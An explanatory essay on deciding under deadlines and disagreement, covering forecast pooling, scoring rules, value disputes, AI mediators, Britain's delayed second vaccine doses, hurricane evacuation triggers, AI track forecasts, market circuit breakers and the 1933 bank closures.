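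The assistant often won't know the answers, but it can mark which ones are guesses and repeat the calculation assuming the town would recover less. With the losses used earlier, evacuating at 2 p.m. and cancelling if the storm turns is better than waiting until 5 p.m. only if cancelling recovers more than 60% of the loss. The mayor can then ask the emergency manager whether the figure is above or below 60%, which is easier to answer than whether an evacuation is reversible.

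## Acting while advisers still disagree

People with a deadline often receive several estimates of the same thing. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who advises the governor of Florida and has hurricane models that give answers of 10%, 25% and 70%. If these were chances of flooding in the mayor's town, where the action threshold is 10%, the mayor would not need to know which model was right, because evacuating would be at least as good as staying under all three estimates.

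As with an unfinished analysis, a disagreement needs settling only if the estimates fall on different sides of an action threshold.

### A reservoir that may be contaminated

Suppose a city's water company finds signs of a sewage leak near a reservoir. A laboratory test for bacteria takes 24 hours. If the water is contaminated and the company does nothing, illness will do 10 points of harm. Cutting off the supply and sending out water tankers would prevent the illness but do 3 points of harm. A notice telling people to boil their water would do only 1 point of harm, but some residents would miss or ignore it, so contaminated water would still do 4 points of harm. A microbiologist puts the chance of contamination at 20%, and an engineer puts it at 70%.

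If p is the chance of contamination, the expected losses are 10p for doing nothing, 1 + 4p for the notice and 3 for cutting off the supply. The notice is better than doing nothing when p is above about 17%, and cutting off the supply is better than the notice when p is above 50%.

Both advisers' estimates are above 17%, so both prefer the notice to doing nothing, and the city can issue it at once. They disagree only about whether to go further, and they would have agreed on that too if the engineer had said 45% instead of 70%.

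The city can also work out how much settling the dispute is worth. If the two advisers are equally likely to be right, issuing the notice loses 2.8 points on average. A city that knew which adviser was right would issue the notice if the figure was 20% and cut off the supply if it was 70%, for an average loss of 2.4. Settling the dispute is therefore worth at most 0.4 points. If another hour of discussion would lose more than that because people are still drinking the water, the city should issue the notice before continuing the discussion.

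### Three ways to combine the advice

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average them, which statisticians call linear pooling. For example, averaging forecasts of 20% and 70% gives 45%.

Another method averages the odds using the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.76, or a probability of about 43%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the method is also called logarithmic pooling.

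Minimax regret considers each adviser's forecast separately instead of combining them. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done. The rule finds each option's largest regret across the forecasts, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the microbiologist's figure is right, cutting off the supply loses 3 points and the notice would have lost 1.8, so cutting off the supply has a regret of 1.2.

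| Option | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 70% | Expected loss at 45% (linear pool) | Expected loss at 43% (geometric pool) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Boil-water notice | **1.8** | 3.8 | **2.8** | **2.7** | **0.8** |
| Cut off the supply | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

All three methods favour the notice. It also has the smallest maximum regret if the city ignores the forecasts and considers only whether the water turns out to be contaminated.

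The result depends on how much harm would occur under the notice, a figure neither adviser has questioned. At a 45% chance of contamination, the notice is better than cutting off the supply only if it limits the harm to about 4.4 points. If the harm would really be 5 because a third of residents don't read English, the city should cut off the supply. The advisers might do better to spend ten minutes on that figure than an hour on their forecasts.

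### When each rule misleads

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the correct pooling rule depends on why the advisers differ. Averaging is right when each forecast describes a different possible case. For example, the microbiologist may be assuming that a valve was closed on Thursday night, and the engineer that it was open. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of contamination is exactly 45%, the average of their forecasts.

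But suppose that only 10% of such alarms in the past turned out to be real, and both advisers started from that figure. The microbiologist then found something slightly worrying in the reservoir's records, and the engineer separately found a cracked pipe. Odds of 10% are 1 to 9. The microbiologist's evidence raised them to 1 to 4, which multiplies them by 2.25, and the engineer's raised them to 7 to 3, which multiplies them by 21. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and each adviser has judged them correctly, the city should apply both:

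1/9 × 2.25 × 21 = 5.25

These odds correspond to a probability of 84%, higher than either forecast. The city should cut off the supply, so all three methods in the table give the wrong answer.

If both advisers had started from 50%, the same method would give 37%, because the microbiologist's evidence would then have been reassuring. An official with time for only one question should therefore ask each adviser what figure they started from and what they have seen since. Advisers who have read the same report should not count as independent. Tammet and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which scores improved when the organisers moved the pooled forecast further from 50%, as expected if each forecaster knew something the others did not.

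The geometric pool gives much more influence to forecasts close to 0% or 100% than the linear pool does. If the advisers had said 1% and 60%, the linear pool would be about 31% and the geometric pool 11%, so the city would issue the notice only if it used the linear pool. An adviser who says exactly 0% brings the geometric pool to zero whatever anyone else says. That is reasonable if the adviser can rule out contamination, but dangerous if the adviser is overconfident. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) argues that the choice of pool should also depend on how the forecasts will be scored, and pairs the geometric pool with a score that penalises confident mistakes very heavily.

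Minimax regret needs no judgement about which adviser is more likely to be right, which helps when nobody has a basis for one. But a single extreme forecast can decide the result. Suppose nine advisers say 20% and one says 99%. The linear pool is 28%, which favours the notice, but minimax regret favours cutting off the supply. An adviser who wants the supply cut off only has to claim a chance above 80%.

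### Weighting advisers by their record

The city can give more weight to advisers who have forecast well before, instead of counting everyone equally. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Advisers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

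One simple method weights each adviser by 1 divided by their average score. If the engineer has averaged 0.10 and the microbiologist 0.20, the engineer gets two thirds of the weight. The pooled forecast rises to 53%, and the city cuts off the supply. The threshold test applies here too, because the decision changes only if the engineer's weight exceeds 60%.

A short forecasting record mostly reflects luck. One forecaster might say 70% about events that do have a 70% chance, while another knows nothing and always says 50%. The first will have the better average score only 53% of the time after five events, and 77% of the time after twenty. Few officials have made twenty forecasts about reservoir leaks, so weighting their forecasts equally is often more sensible than weighting them by track record.

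### Pooling forecasts from AI models

AI models can build a track record much faster than human advisers, because researchers can give them hundreds of questions at once. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions and found that it worked well to combine them using simple weights learned from how the models had agreed in the past.

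Asking one system several times also helps. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging several independent forecasts was far more accurate than using one, though forecasts beyond the first handful added little. Taking the median of ten forecasts, or dropping the highest and lowest before averaging, did about as well as the plain average.

Ten answers from one model are still not ten advisers, since they tend to share the same mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) sets out the standard formula for squared error:

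error of the average = average error − diversity

For two forecasts, diversity is the square of half the gap between them. The microbiologist's and engineer's forecasts are 0.5 apart, so their diversity is 0.0625. If the water is contaminated, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.09, which average 0.365, and the pooled forecast of 45% scores 0.3025. The difference is 0.0625, and it would be the same if the water were clean. If both advisers said 45%, diversity would be zero and pooling would not improve the score.

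An office with a budget for five AI forecasts may do better to mix models than to take all five from the most accurate one. In one test, the best set of five had two forecasts from one model, one from each of three others and none from a fifth. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated, so a set drawn from several of the newest models may be less varied than expected.

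*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that letting models discuss a question before they answer made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model. Giving each member different evidence prevented herding, in which members move towards each other's answers. Staff could do the same by giving the flood maps to one assistant and the hospital records to another.

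Pooled forecasts are not always more accurate than the best single forecaster's. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well AI models and human experts predicted the success of new ventures. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.74 with the results. Adding the best human expert lowered this to 0.67, and pooling all 20 models also did worse than the best one alone. Combining two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, raised the correlation to 0.77, but a gain that small could be due to chance. The researchers knew which forecaster was best only after the results were in. An official who has to choose beforehand may pick the wrong one, and pooling protects against that.

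A pooled forecast doesn't show whether the advisers disagreed. Two advisers who both said 45% produce the same pooled forecast of 45% as one who said 20% and another who said 70%, but only the second pair still has a disagreement to discuss. An assistant that reports a pooled forecast should show the separate forecasts beside it.

### When the dispute is about values

Suppose a doctor joins the call and objects to cutting off the supply because patients on home dialysis need running water. The doctor thinks a shutoff should count as a loss of 9 points rather than 3. At a 45% chance of contamination, the notice loses 2.8 points, which is less than either figure, so the group can choose the notice without settling the disagreement. At 70%, the notice loses 3.8 points, and the choice depends on whose figure the city uses.

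Splitting the difference and using 6 is harder to justify than averaging forecasts. Saturday's laboratory results will show which forecast was closer, but no test can show which value for a dialysis patient's safety is right. A point may also mean different things to the doctor and the engineer, and a doctor who wrote down 90 would control the average. The most serious objection is that some people do not think such a harm should be traded at all, and for them an average of 6 is a decision to overrule them, presented as arithmetic.

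The city has to choose, and any choice implies some trade-off between the two harms, but a person with the authority to choose can make that trade-off openly. An analyst or an AI assistant can report that at a 70% chance of contamination, the city should cut off the supply only if it counts the harm of doing so as less than 3.8 points, and the mayor can then decide and take responsibility for the decision.

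People can often agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. In one of his examples, people support protecting endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature and others because the species might yield new medicines. In the water case, the doctor may support the notice because residents have a right to know about the risk, the engineer because it will reduce illness, and the city's lawyer because it limits the city's liability. With an hour left, it makes sense to ask everyone which actions they could accept before asking why.

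These agreements leave the next decision mostly open. If Saturday's test is clean but a second one is due on Sunday, the lawyer may want to keep the notice in place while the engineer wants to lift it. The group can avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing on Friday which result will end the notice.

If the group still disagrees when time runs out, it can vote, but the result can depend on the voting method. Suppose nine council members share the loss figures above but differ about the chance of contamination. Four say 10% and want to do nothing, two say 30% and want the notice, and three say 70% and want to cut off the supply. If each votes for a favourite, doing nothing wins with four votes, although five of the nine would prefer the notice. If they vote on two options at a time, the notice beats doing nothing by five to four and cutting off the supply by six to three. These two votes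 can be taken quickly by show of hands. Voting still ignores how strongly people feel, and the dialysis patients have no vote, so the council should record the doctor's objection whatever the result.

### AI mediators and the minority

AI systems can also help a group find wording that most members accept. The best-known such system, the Habermas Machine, collects people's written opinions, drafts a group statement, and revises it after they criticise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the original experiments, in which the machine found common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised statements tended to give the minority too much weight.

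In those experiments, the system did not silence dissenters, but a single statement can still hide who disagrees and why, which a mayor needs to know. The online tool Pol.is instead has people vote on each other's statements and groups participants by how they voted, to produce a map of the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026), which compares the two, points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. With 45 minutes left, a group probably has time for one round.

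Other researchers have tried to protect dissenters directly. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a chatbot that receives a junior member's objection privately, rewords it, and argues for it as its own view. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared this arrangement with a simpler one, in which the AI posts its own arguments against the emerging majority view.

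The AI's own counterarguments made junior members feel less isolated and more satisfied. When the AI passed on their private messages instead, they took part more but felt less safe speaking up. Senior members tended to discount anything the AI wrote, so juniors watched the group ignore their views. Across all conditions, 80% of decisions still followed the senior members' preference, so neither method gave dissenters much influence. The groups did not necessarily decide badly, since senior members may be right more often.

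*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a counterargument the group ignores can leave the minority worse off. It suggests that the AI ask a question before the vote, such as which risk the favoured option increases and how the group will manage it. A chair can enforce this by delaying the vote until someone answers.

### Writing down the bet

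An explicit bet keeps the disagreement on record after the group has acted. The city's record for Friday night might look like this.

| Entry | What the city writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Boil-water notice from 9 p.m. |
| Forecasts of contamination | Microbiologist 20%, engineer 70%, average 45% |
| Assumed losses | Illness: 10 without action, 4 with the notice. Notice: 1. Cutting off the supply: 3. |
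| Dissent | The engineer would cut off the supply now, because of the cracked pipe. |
| How the city will score the forecasts | Laboratory result, due at 8 p.m. on Saturday, for water taken before the notice |
| What would show the reasoning wrong | A phone survey on Saturday morning finds that fewer than 56% of households are boiling their water. |

If harm falls in proportion to the number of households that boil their water, at least 56% must do so for the notice to keep harm below the 4.4-point limit.

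The city should choose a test that its own action can't affect. If it cuts off the supply and nobody falls ill, the engineer will say that the action worked, and the microbiologist will say that there was never any danger. Testing water taken from the reservoir before anyone acted can settle the disagreement.

If the laboratory finds bacteria, the microbiologist scores 0.64 and the engineer 0.09, and both scores go into their records. The decision is harder to score than the forecasts because, as with the mayor's storm, the outcome alone does not show whether the choice was right. The survey is a better test, since it checks an assumption the choice depended on. If only 40% of households are boiling their water, the city made an error that it can correct, even if the water turns out to be clean.

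### Britain's delayed second doses

In December 2020, the UK had to decide how to use a small supply of Covid-19 vaccine. Whitty (2025), England's chief medical officer at the time, gave the UK Covid inquiry an account of the decision, with dates. The regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine as two doses at least 21 days apart. Before that approval, on 30 November, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, considered a longer gap so that twice as many people could have a first dose quickly. It chose 28 days, partly because of the legal risk of departing from the expected approval, but agreed to look again if there was a "substantial change in the epidemiology".

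The policy changed within three weeks, when a much more transmissible variant spread through the country. On 22 December JCVI decided that the gap could be up to 12 weeks. Officials spoke to Pfizer on the evening of 29 December. The company understood the case for the change but could not endorse it. The four UK nations' chief medical officers announced the new policy the next day.

The evidence on how well one Pfizer dose protected people was thin. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) gives two figures. The trial had reported 52% between the doses, but that included illness in the first days, before the vaccine could work. Counting only days 15 to 21 gave 89%, with a plausible range of 52% to 97%. Almost everyone in the trial received a second dose after that, so there was no evidence about protection from one dose beyond three weeks.

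Two doses can give one person 95% protection or give two people one dose each. If both people face the same risk, spreading the doses prevents more illness as long as one dose gives more than 47.5% protection. By this rough calculation, JCVI did not need to settle which of its two figures was right, because both were above that threshold. The important question was whether protection would last. If it had started at 89% on day 21 and fallen steadily to nothing by day 84, it would have averaged 44.5%, and the delay would have been a mistake.

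In the BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021), the surgeon John Robertson and four colleagues warned that delaying the second dose from day 21 to day 84 could save fewer lives than the original schedule if protection fell substantially in between. They pointed to animal studies in which antibodies fell markedly about 28 days after one dose of a similar vaccine. They asked the JCVI, the UK's vaccine advisory committee, to publish its data, and called for randomised trials of the two schedules if the delay went ahead. The US regulator, the FDA, called such changes premature. DW reported that the World Health Organization accepted a gap of six weeks, but only in exceptional circumstances.

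The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination* (2021) collected other reactions to delaying the second dose. The virologist Paul Bieniasz feared that large numbers of partly protected people would help a vaccine-resistant virus to evolve. The British Society for Immunology thought an eight-week delay was unlikely to weaken the response to the second dose. The British Medical Association called the change "unreasonable and totally unfair" to patients who already had appointments, and one of its leaders wanted bookings for the oldest and most vulnerable to be honoured.

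JCVI's deputy chair and two colleagues defended the committee with an estimate that others could check. In *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (BMJ, 2021), they expected every 260 to 330 first doses given to people over 80 to prevent one death, so a million extra doses would prevent about 3,000 to 4,000 deaths.

*Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* (Amirthalingam, Lopez Bernal and colleagues, 2021) later used antibody tests from 750 people and national testing records. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) modelled what would have happened in England with a three-week gap between doses. O'Hare's *Delaying second doses of vaccine reduced COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* reports a similar model from Imperial College London.

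| Question | Expected or feared at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much protection does one Pfizer dose give? | About 89% | 53–58% against illness with symptoms, after 28 days |
| Does it last? | JCVI expected about 12 weeks; Robertson feared a substantial fall | Only a modest decline by about ten weeks |
| Does a late second dose work as well? | JCVI expected it to work as well or better | Antibody levels about ten times as high after a gap of 65–84 days as after 19–29 days, and better protection |
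| How many deaths did the delay prevent? | 3,000–4,000 per million extra first doses in over-80s | 4,000–9,000 in England by September 2021 (Keeling and colleagues); about 10,000 (Imperial) |

JCVI's estimate of protection from one dose was much too high, although the later figure measures something slightly different and involves a new variant. The decision still came out well because it required only about 47.5% protection from one dose. According to the Imperial team, delaying second doses also left more people protected when the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021. Few people had planned for that benefit, so a fair assessment should not give the decision-makers full credit for it.

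The evidence has weak points. Nobody ran a programme-wide version of the randomised comparison that the critics wanted, and people with different gaps between doses may have differed in other ways. Mary Ramsay, head of immunisation at Public Health England, co-wrote both the defence of the policy and the later evaluation by Amirthalingam and colleagues. Both models assume that people would have behaved the same way under either schedule, even with thousands more in hospital. The Imperial model also includes only the variants that England had, so it cannot test Bieniasz's fear of resistance.

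The result also depended on conditions in England. *Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity*, which modelled the Czech epidemic, found that a 21-day gap was better than 42 days when the epidemic was mild, vaccine was plentiful and the vaccine worked mainly by preventing infection. The UK, by contrast, had a severe epidemic and very little vaccine.

The decision was incomplete as an explicit bet because JCVI's statement called a greater benefit "highly likely" without giving a probability, and did not say how far protection would have to fall before the country returned to a shorter gap between doses. Officials did keep watching the data. Keeling and colleagues note that in May 2021 they cut the gap to eight weeks because they were worried about how well one dose worked against Delta.

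Someone can accept every number in the table and still agree with the BMA that it was unfair to postpone existing appointments. The health service had promised elderly patients a second dose in three weeks, and it broke that promise to protect people who had not had a first.

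## Preparing before the deadline and gaining time

Britain's vaccine committee was able to change the gap between doses quickly in December 2020, probably in part because its members had already compared longer gaps before the new variant spread. People who do some of their thinking before a deadline appears can decide quickly without being careless, and sometimes they can also postpone the deadline.

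### Using quiet periods

Most computers sit idle for much of the day. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, worked out how a program should use this time to start on problems that nobody has posed yet. To minimize the expected wait, the program should finish the most likely problem before starting the next most likely. An hour of advance work on a problem with a 30% chance of coming next saves 0.3 hours on average, and an hour on one with a 20% chance saves 0.2, however long either problem takes to solve. The program therefore only needs to rank the problems by likelihood and can do without exact probabilities.

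Delay does more harm in some emergencies than in others. If the harm grows steadily, Horvitz showed, the program should rank problems by their probability multiplied by the loss per hour. Suppose the coastal town's AI assistant has four idle hours in April, enough for one of these three analyses:

| Next emergency | Chance | Loss per hour of delay | Expected saving per hour of advance work |
|---|---|---|---|
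| Long power cut | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Hurricane | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Chemical spill on the railway | 5% | 60 points | 3 points |

The assistant should start with the chemical spill, although it is the least likely of the three. This ranking fails under a hard deadline, because losses then jump instead of growing steadily. If an analysis takes five hours and the mayor will have only four, the mayor gets an answer in time only if the assistant does an hour of the work in advance.

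Windows Vista's SuperFetch loads programs into memory before the user opens them (InformationWeek, *Microsoft Predicts The Future With Vista's SuperFetch*). In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models, splitting mathematics problems into background facts and a question. The model first received only the facts, predicted likely questions, and wrote notes to help answer them. When the question arrived, the model worked from these notes and needed about a fifth of the usual computing to reach the same accuracy.

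Writing the notes also takes computing. When ten questions shared the same facts, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much as computing in idle time. With only one or two questions, the notes could cost more than they saved. On a more realistic software task, the notes reduced computing at answer time by only about a third. Models given plenty of time to answer did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

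The savings were largest when the question was easy to predict from the facts. In April, the town's assistant can predict that someone will ask which residents on the lowest streets have no car. It is less likely to predict that a lorry will block the road and someone will ask whether buses can use the farm track.

### Choosing a trigger

Officials can also decide in advance how much danger justifies acting, while nobody is frightened and no hotel owner is on the phone. The simplest rule, which Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, take as their starting point, is to prepare if:

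C < p × L

C is the cost of preparing, p is the chance that the storm strikes, and L is the loss if it strikes an unprepared place. The threshold for p is C ÷ L, which is 10% in the mayor's case.

A commander can check a threshold by using the rule in reverse to calculate the loss it implies. Taylor (2007) put the cost of fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina at about $30–50 million. A commander who sets the threshold at 10% therefore values the loss that evacuation prevents at about $300–500 million, and can consider whether that seems right.

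The simple rule leaves out the option of deciding later, so Regnier and Harr subtract the value of waiting from p × L. This makes the threshold change as the deadline approaches, so a town that sets one threshold for the whole afternoon will have the wrong one for part of it. With the earlier figures for the 5 p.m. forecast and for cancelling, the mayor should evacuate at 2 p.m. only if the chance of flooding is above about 28%. By 5 p.m., with no further forecast due before the deadline, the threshold is 14%, because evacuating then loses 14 points.

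*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) found that, in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning for future forecasts saved up to 8% compared with repeatedly applying the simple rule to the latest forecast.

### False alarms, misses and ignored triggers

An evacuation trigger that rarely misses a hurricane produces many false alarms. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008), Eva Regnier calculated that officials who accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be unnecessary, and over 90% in some places. Forecasts have improved greatly since then, so the rates are probably lower now.

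False alarms can kill people. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that more than 3.5 million people were on the roads in southeast Texas before Hurricane Rita in 2005, and that residents of low-lying Galveston got stuck behind evacuating inland families. Wunneburger, Peacock and colleagues report that 66% of the evacuees came from safe areas, that journeys took 12 to 36 hours in temperatures near 100°F, and that 107 people died during the evacuation. Evacuation planners therefore have to persuade people on high ground to stay home as well as get others out.

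Misses can be far worse. A month earlier, New Orleans mayor Ray Nagin had ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before Hurricane Katrina came ashore. He later admitted that the order could have come sooner, according to WUSF's *20 years after Katrina, Louisiana still struggles with hurricane evacuation plans* (2025). About 100,000 people stayed in the city. The storm killed about 1,800 people, though late orders were only one cause, as the levees also failed.

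Leaders have understandable reasons to ignore a trigger. If 76% of evacuations are false alarms, an official who refuses to order one will seem right about three times in four. Ordering an evacuation also causes certain, visible harm to prevent harm that is only possible.

Some overrides are sensible, because the people who wrote the trigger could not foresee everything. If a landslide has blocked the only road, the mayor should not send 9,000 people onto it. But "the storm will probably miss us" is not a good reason to override, since whoever set the threshold at 14% already expected most storms to miss. The council could have the order go out automatically unless the mayor cancels it and records a fact the plan does not cover.

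A trigger can also fail because nobody can tell in time whether a storm meets it. Louisiana can turn every lane of its main evacuation routes outbound, but only if the storm meets several conditions at least 72 hours before landfall. In 2020, Hurricane Laura's winds strengthened by 65 mph in 24 hours. Three days before landfall, such a storm may look too weak to justify the measure, and by the time it looks dangerous, the 72-hour deadline has passed.

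AI developers have adopted triggers too. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4, not having established that the model had reached the threshold but no longer able to rule it out. Like a low evacuation threshold, this treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm. A weakness of these policies is that each company writes its own triggers and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

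### What better forecasts add

The clearance time determines which forecast an official can use. Florida's planners count the time people spend securing their homes and sitting in traffic as part of it. Their standard scenarios assume that departures spread over 12 hours, according to the Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program's *Evacuation Study Summary Document*. For a Category 3 hurricane, Plan Hillsborough (2022) projected a clearance time of 24 hours in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. Officials there have to act on a forecast that will be at least a day old when the storm arrives, and big cities often need two or three days.

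*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts with computer models for the 2025 season. The table gives the average error, in nautical miles, in the positions forecast for Atlantic storms by the Center and by Google DeepMind's AI model. The last column estimates how many hours shorter the official forecast's lead time had to be to match the AI model's accuracy.

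| Hours ahead | Official error | DeepMind error | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 8 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 11 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 9 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 2 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | None |

For a decision 48 to 72 hours ahead, the AI model gained roughly ten hours. That could matter a lot, because *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that in some regions, each six-hour reduction in lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. But the hours in the table come from average errors over one season with few storms, and the official forecasts may already include some of the benefit, because the Center's forecasters began using AI models that year.

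The AI model seems to have done well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September, the model's five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific combined. This does not show that the model has improved in the Atlantic. In 2025 it was barely ahead there at four days and slightly behind at five, but it was already well ahead at both ranges in the eastern Pacific, so the Pacific could account for the combined lead.

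However, its forecasts can swing back and forth from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model had the lowest average error, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A town that ties its trigger to these forecasts might order an evacuation at noon and cancel it at six. It could require two forecasts in a row above the threshold, but waiting for the second would take six of the ten hours gained.

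Better track forecasts also don't solve Louisiana's problem with storms that strengthen quickly. In the Atlantic in 2025, official wind-speed forecasts for 60 hours ahead and beyond had errors 40–50% above the five-year average, and DeepMind's model did only about as well.

### Making the last safe moment later

A town that can evacuate faster can wait for a better forecast before deciding whether to do so. Regnier (2008) estimated that cutting the lead time for big population centres from 72 to 48 hours could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

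Hillsborough's planners tested three ways to shorten their clearance time, and only getting people to respond sooner to the evacuation order worked. Elsewhere, changing how roads are used can help. Florida lets drivers use the hard shoulder, which takes two to four hours to set up, while Louisiana's plan allows 22 hours to prepare the roads to reverse the lanes. Louisiana's shoulders are too narrow for Florida's method, and WUSF reports that widening them would cost at least $1 billion.

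Decision time can also shrink. In May 2025 Galveston moved its mandatory evacuation order from 36 to 60 hours before landfall because of roadworks on the motorway inland, as ABC13's *Galveston officials plan to give additional advance notice* (2025) reports. In the 2025 table, the official error is about 50% larger at 60 hours than at 36. A month later, Florida raised the evacuation time limit that restricts building in the Florida Keys from 24 hours to 24.5, which allowed up to 900 new building rights, according to Keys Weekly's *Florida Keys Get Up to 900 New Building Rights*. The change takes half an hour from the time available to decide about a hurricane, a small loss that few people buying a house there will consider.

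### Stopping the market

An authority can sometimes stop an emergency that people are causing by rushing. After the stock market crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during most of the day stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The pauses give investors time to find out what has happened and brokers time to collect money they are owed.

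However, a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices may fall faster as they approach the limit. On 27 October 1997, the first time a market-wide halt took effect, the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m. After a half-hour pause, it fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Traders may have been rushing to sell before another halt, or they may have used the pause to absorb bad news from Asia. The index recovered more than half of its loss the next day.

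China's experience in January 2016 is stronger evidence of a rush. Its new system stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the system after four days of trading.

American markets halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and prices never fell the 13% that would have triggered a second halt on the same day. A review by exchanges and investment firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the reviewers had helped to run the system they were judging. One likely reason the American halts went better than the Chinese ones is that American traders had six percentage points left before the next halt, while Chinese traders had only two and then faced being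 unable to trade until the next day. Nobody has run the same crash with and without a halt, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the design mattered.

### Closing the banks

In a bank run, each depositor has to withdraw before the bank's cash runs out, and withdrawals made out of fear bring that deadline closer. When Michigan's governor closed the state's banks on 14 February 1933, depositors in other states worried that their banks would be next and hurried to withdraw. Local pauses like Michigan's helped to spread the run, and by the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March, most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals.

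Roosevelt closed every bank in the country from 6 March. Three days later, Congress passed an emergency law that let officials reopen the banks they judged sound and supply them with new currency. On 12 March, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio, and banks began to reopen the next day. Within two weeks, people had returned more than half of the cash they had been hoarding.

The economic historian William Silber gives most of the credit to the emergency law, which people understood as a promise that their money was safe in any bank that reopened. If he is right, the national closure worked because the government used the week to remove the reason for the run, which Michigan's closure did not do. Because the closure was national, people also could not turn to banks in neighbouring states. It still did harm, since thousands of banks could not reopen immediately and about 2,000 never did.

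### Wrong plans, old plans and opponents

The chances in the assistant's April table add up to 75%, leaving 25% for emergencies that nobody listed. Horvitz recommended including such a category so that the known problems do not seem to cover everything, although a program cannot solve an unspecified problem in advance. A town can still prepare things that would help in most emergencies, such as a list of residents who need transport, spare buses and a rule about who decides if nobody can reach the mayor. Britain entered 2020 with a plan for pandemic flu but faced Covid-19 instead. When a plan is for the wrong emergency, a detailed one may be worse than a general one, because frightened people tend to follow it anyway.

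Analysis done in advance also goes out of date. Galveston's 36-hour rule was reasonable until the roadworks began, and an assistant that had stored it would have given the old answer quickly and confidently. Staff can reduce this risk by storing each result with the facts it depends on, such as the number of open lanes, and having the assistant check those facts every month. Old false alarm rates need the same checks. Cangialosi and colleagues report that track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, so a threshold based on 2005 forecasts is probably wrong today.

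Opponents are harder to plan for because they can react to the plan. If a port closes whenever it receives two bomb threats in a day, anyone can close it by phoning in two threats. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, but then the public can't check whether officials followed it. An opponent can also keep working during a pause, as the Soviet missile crews in Cuba did.

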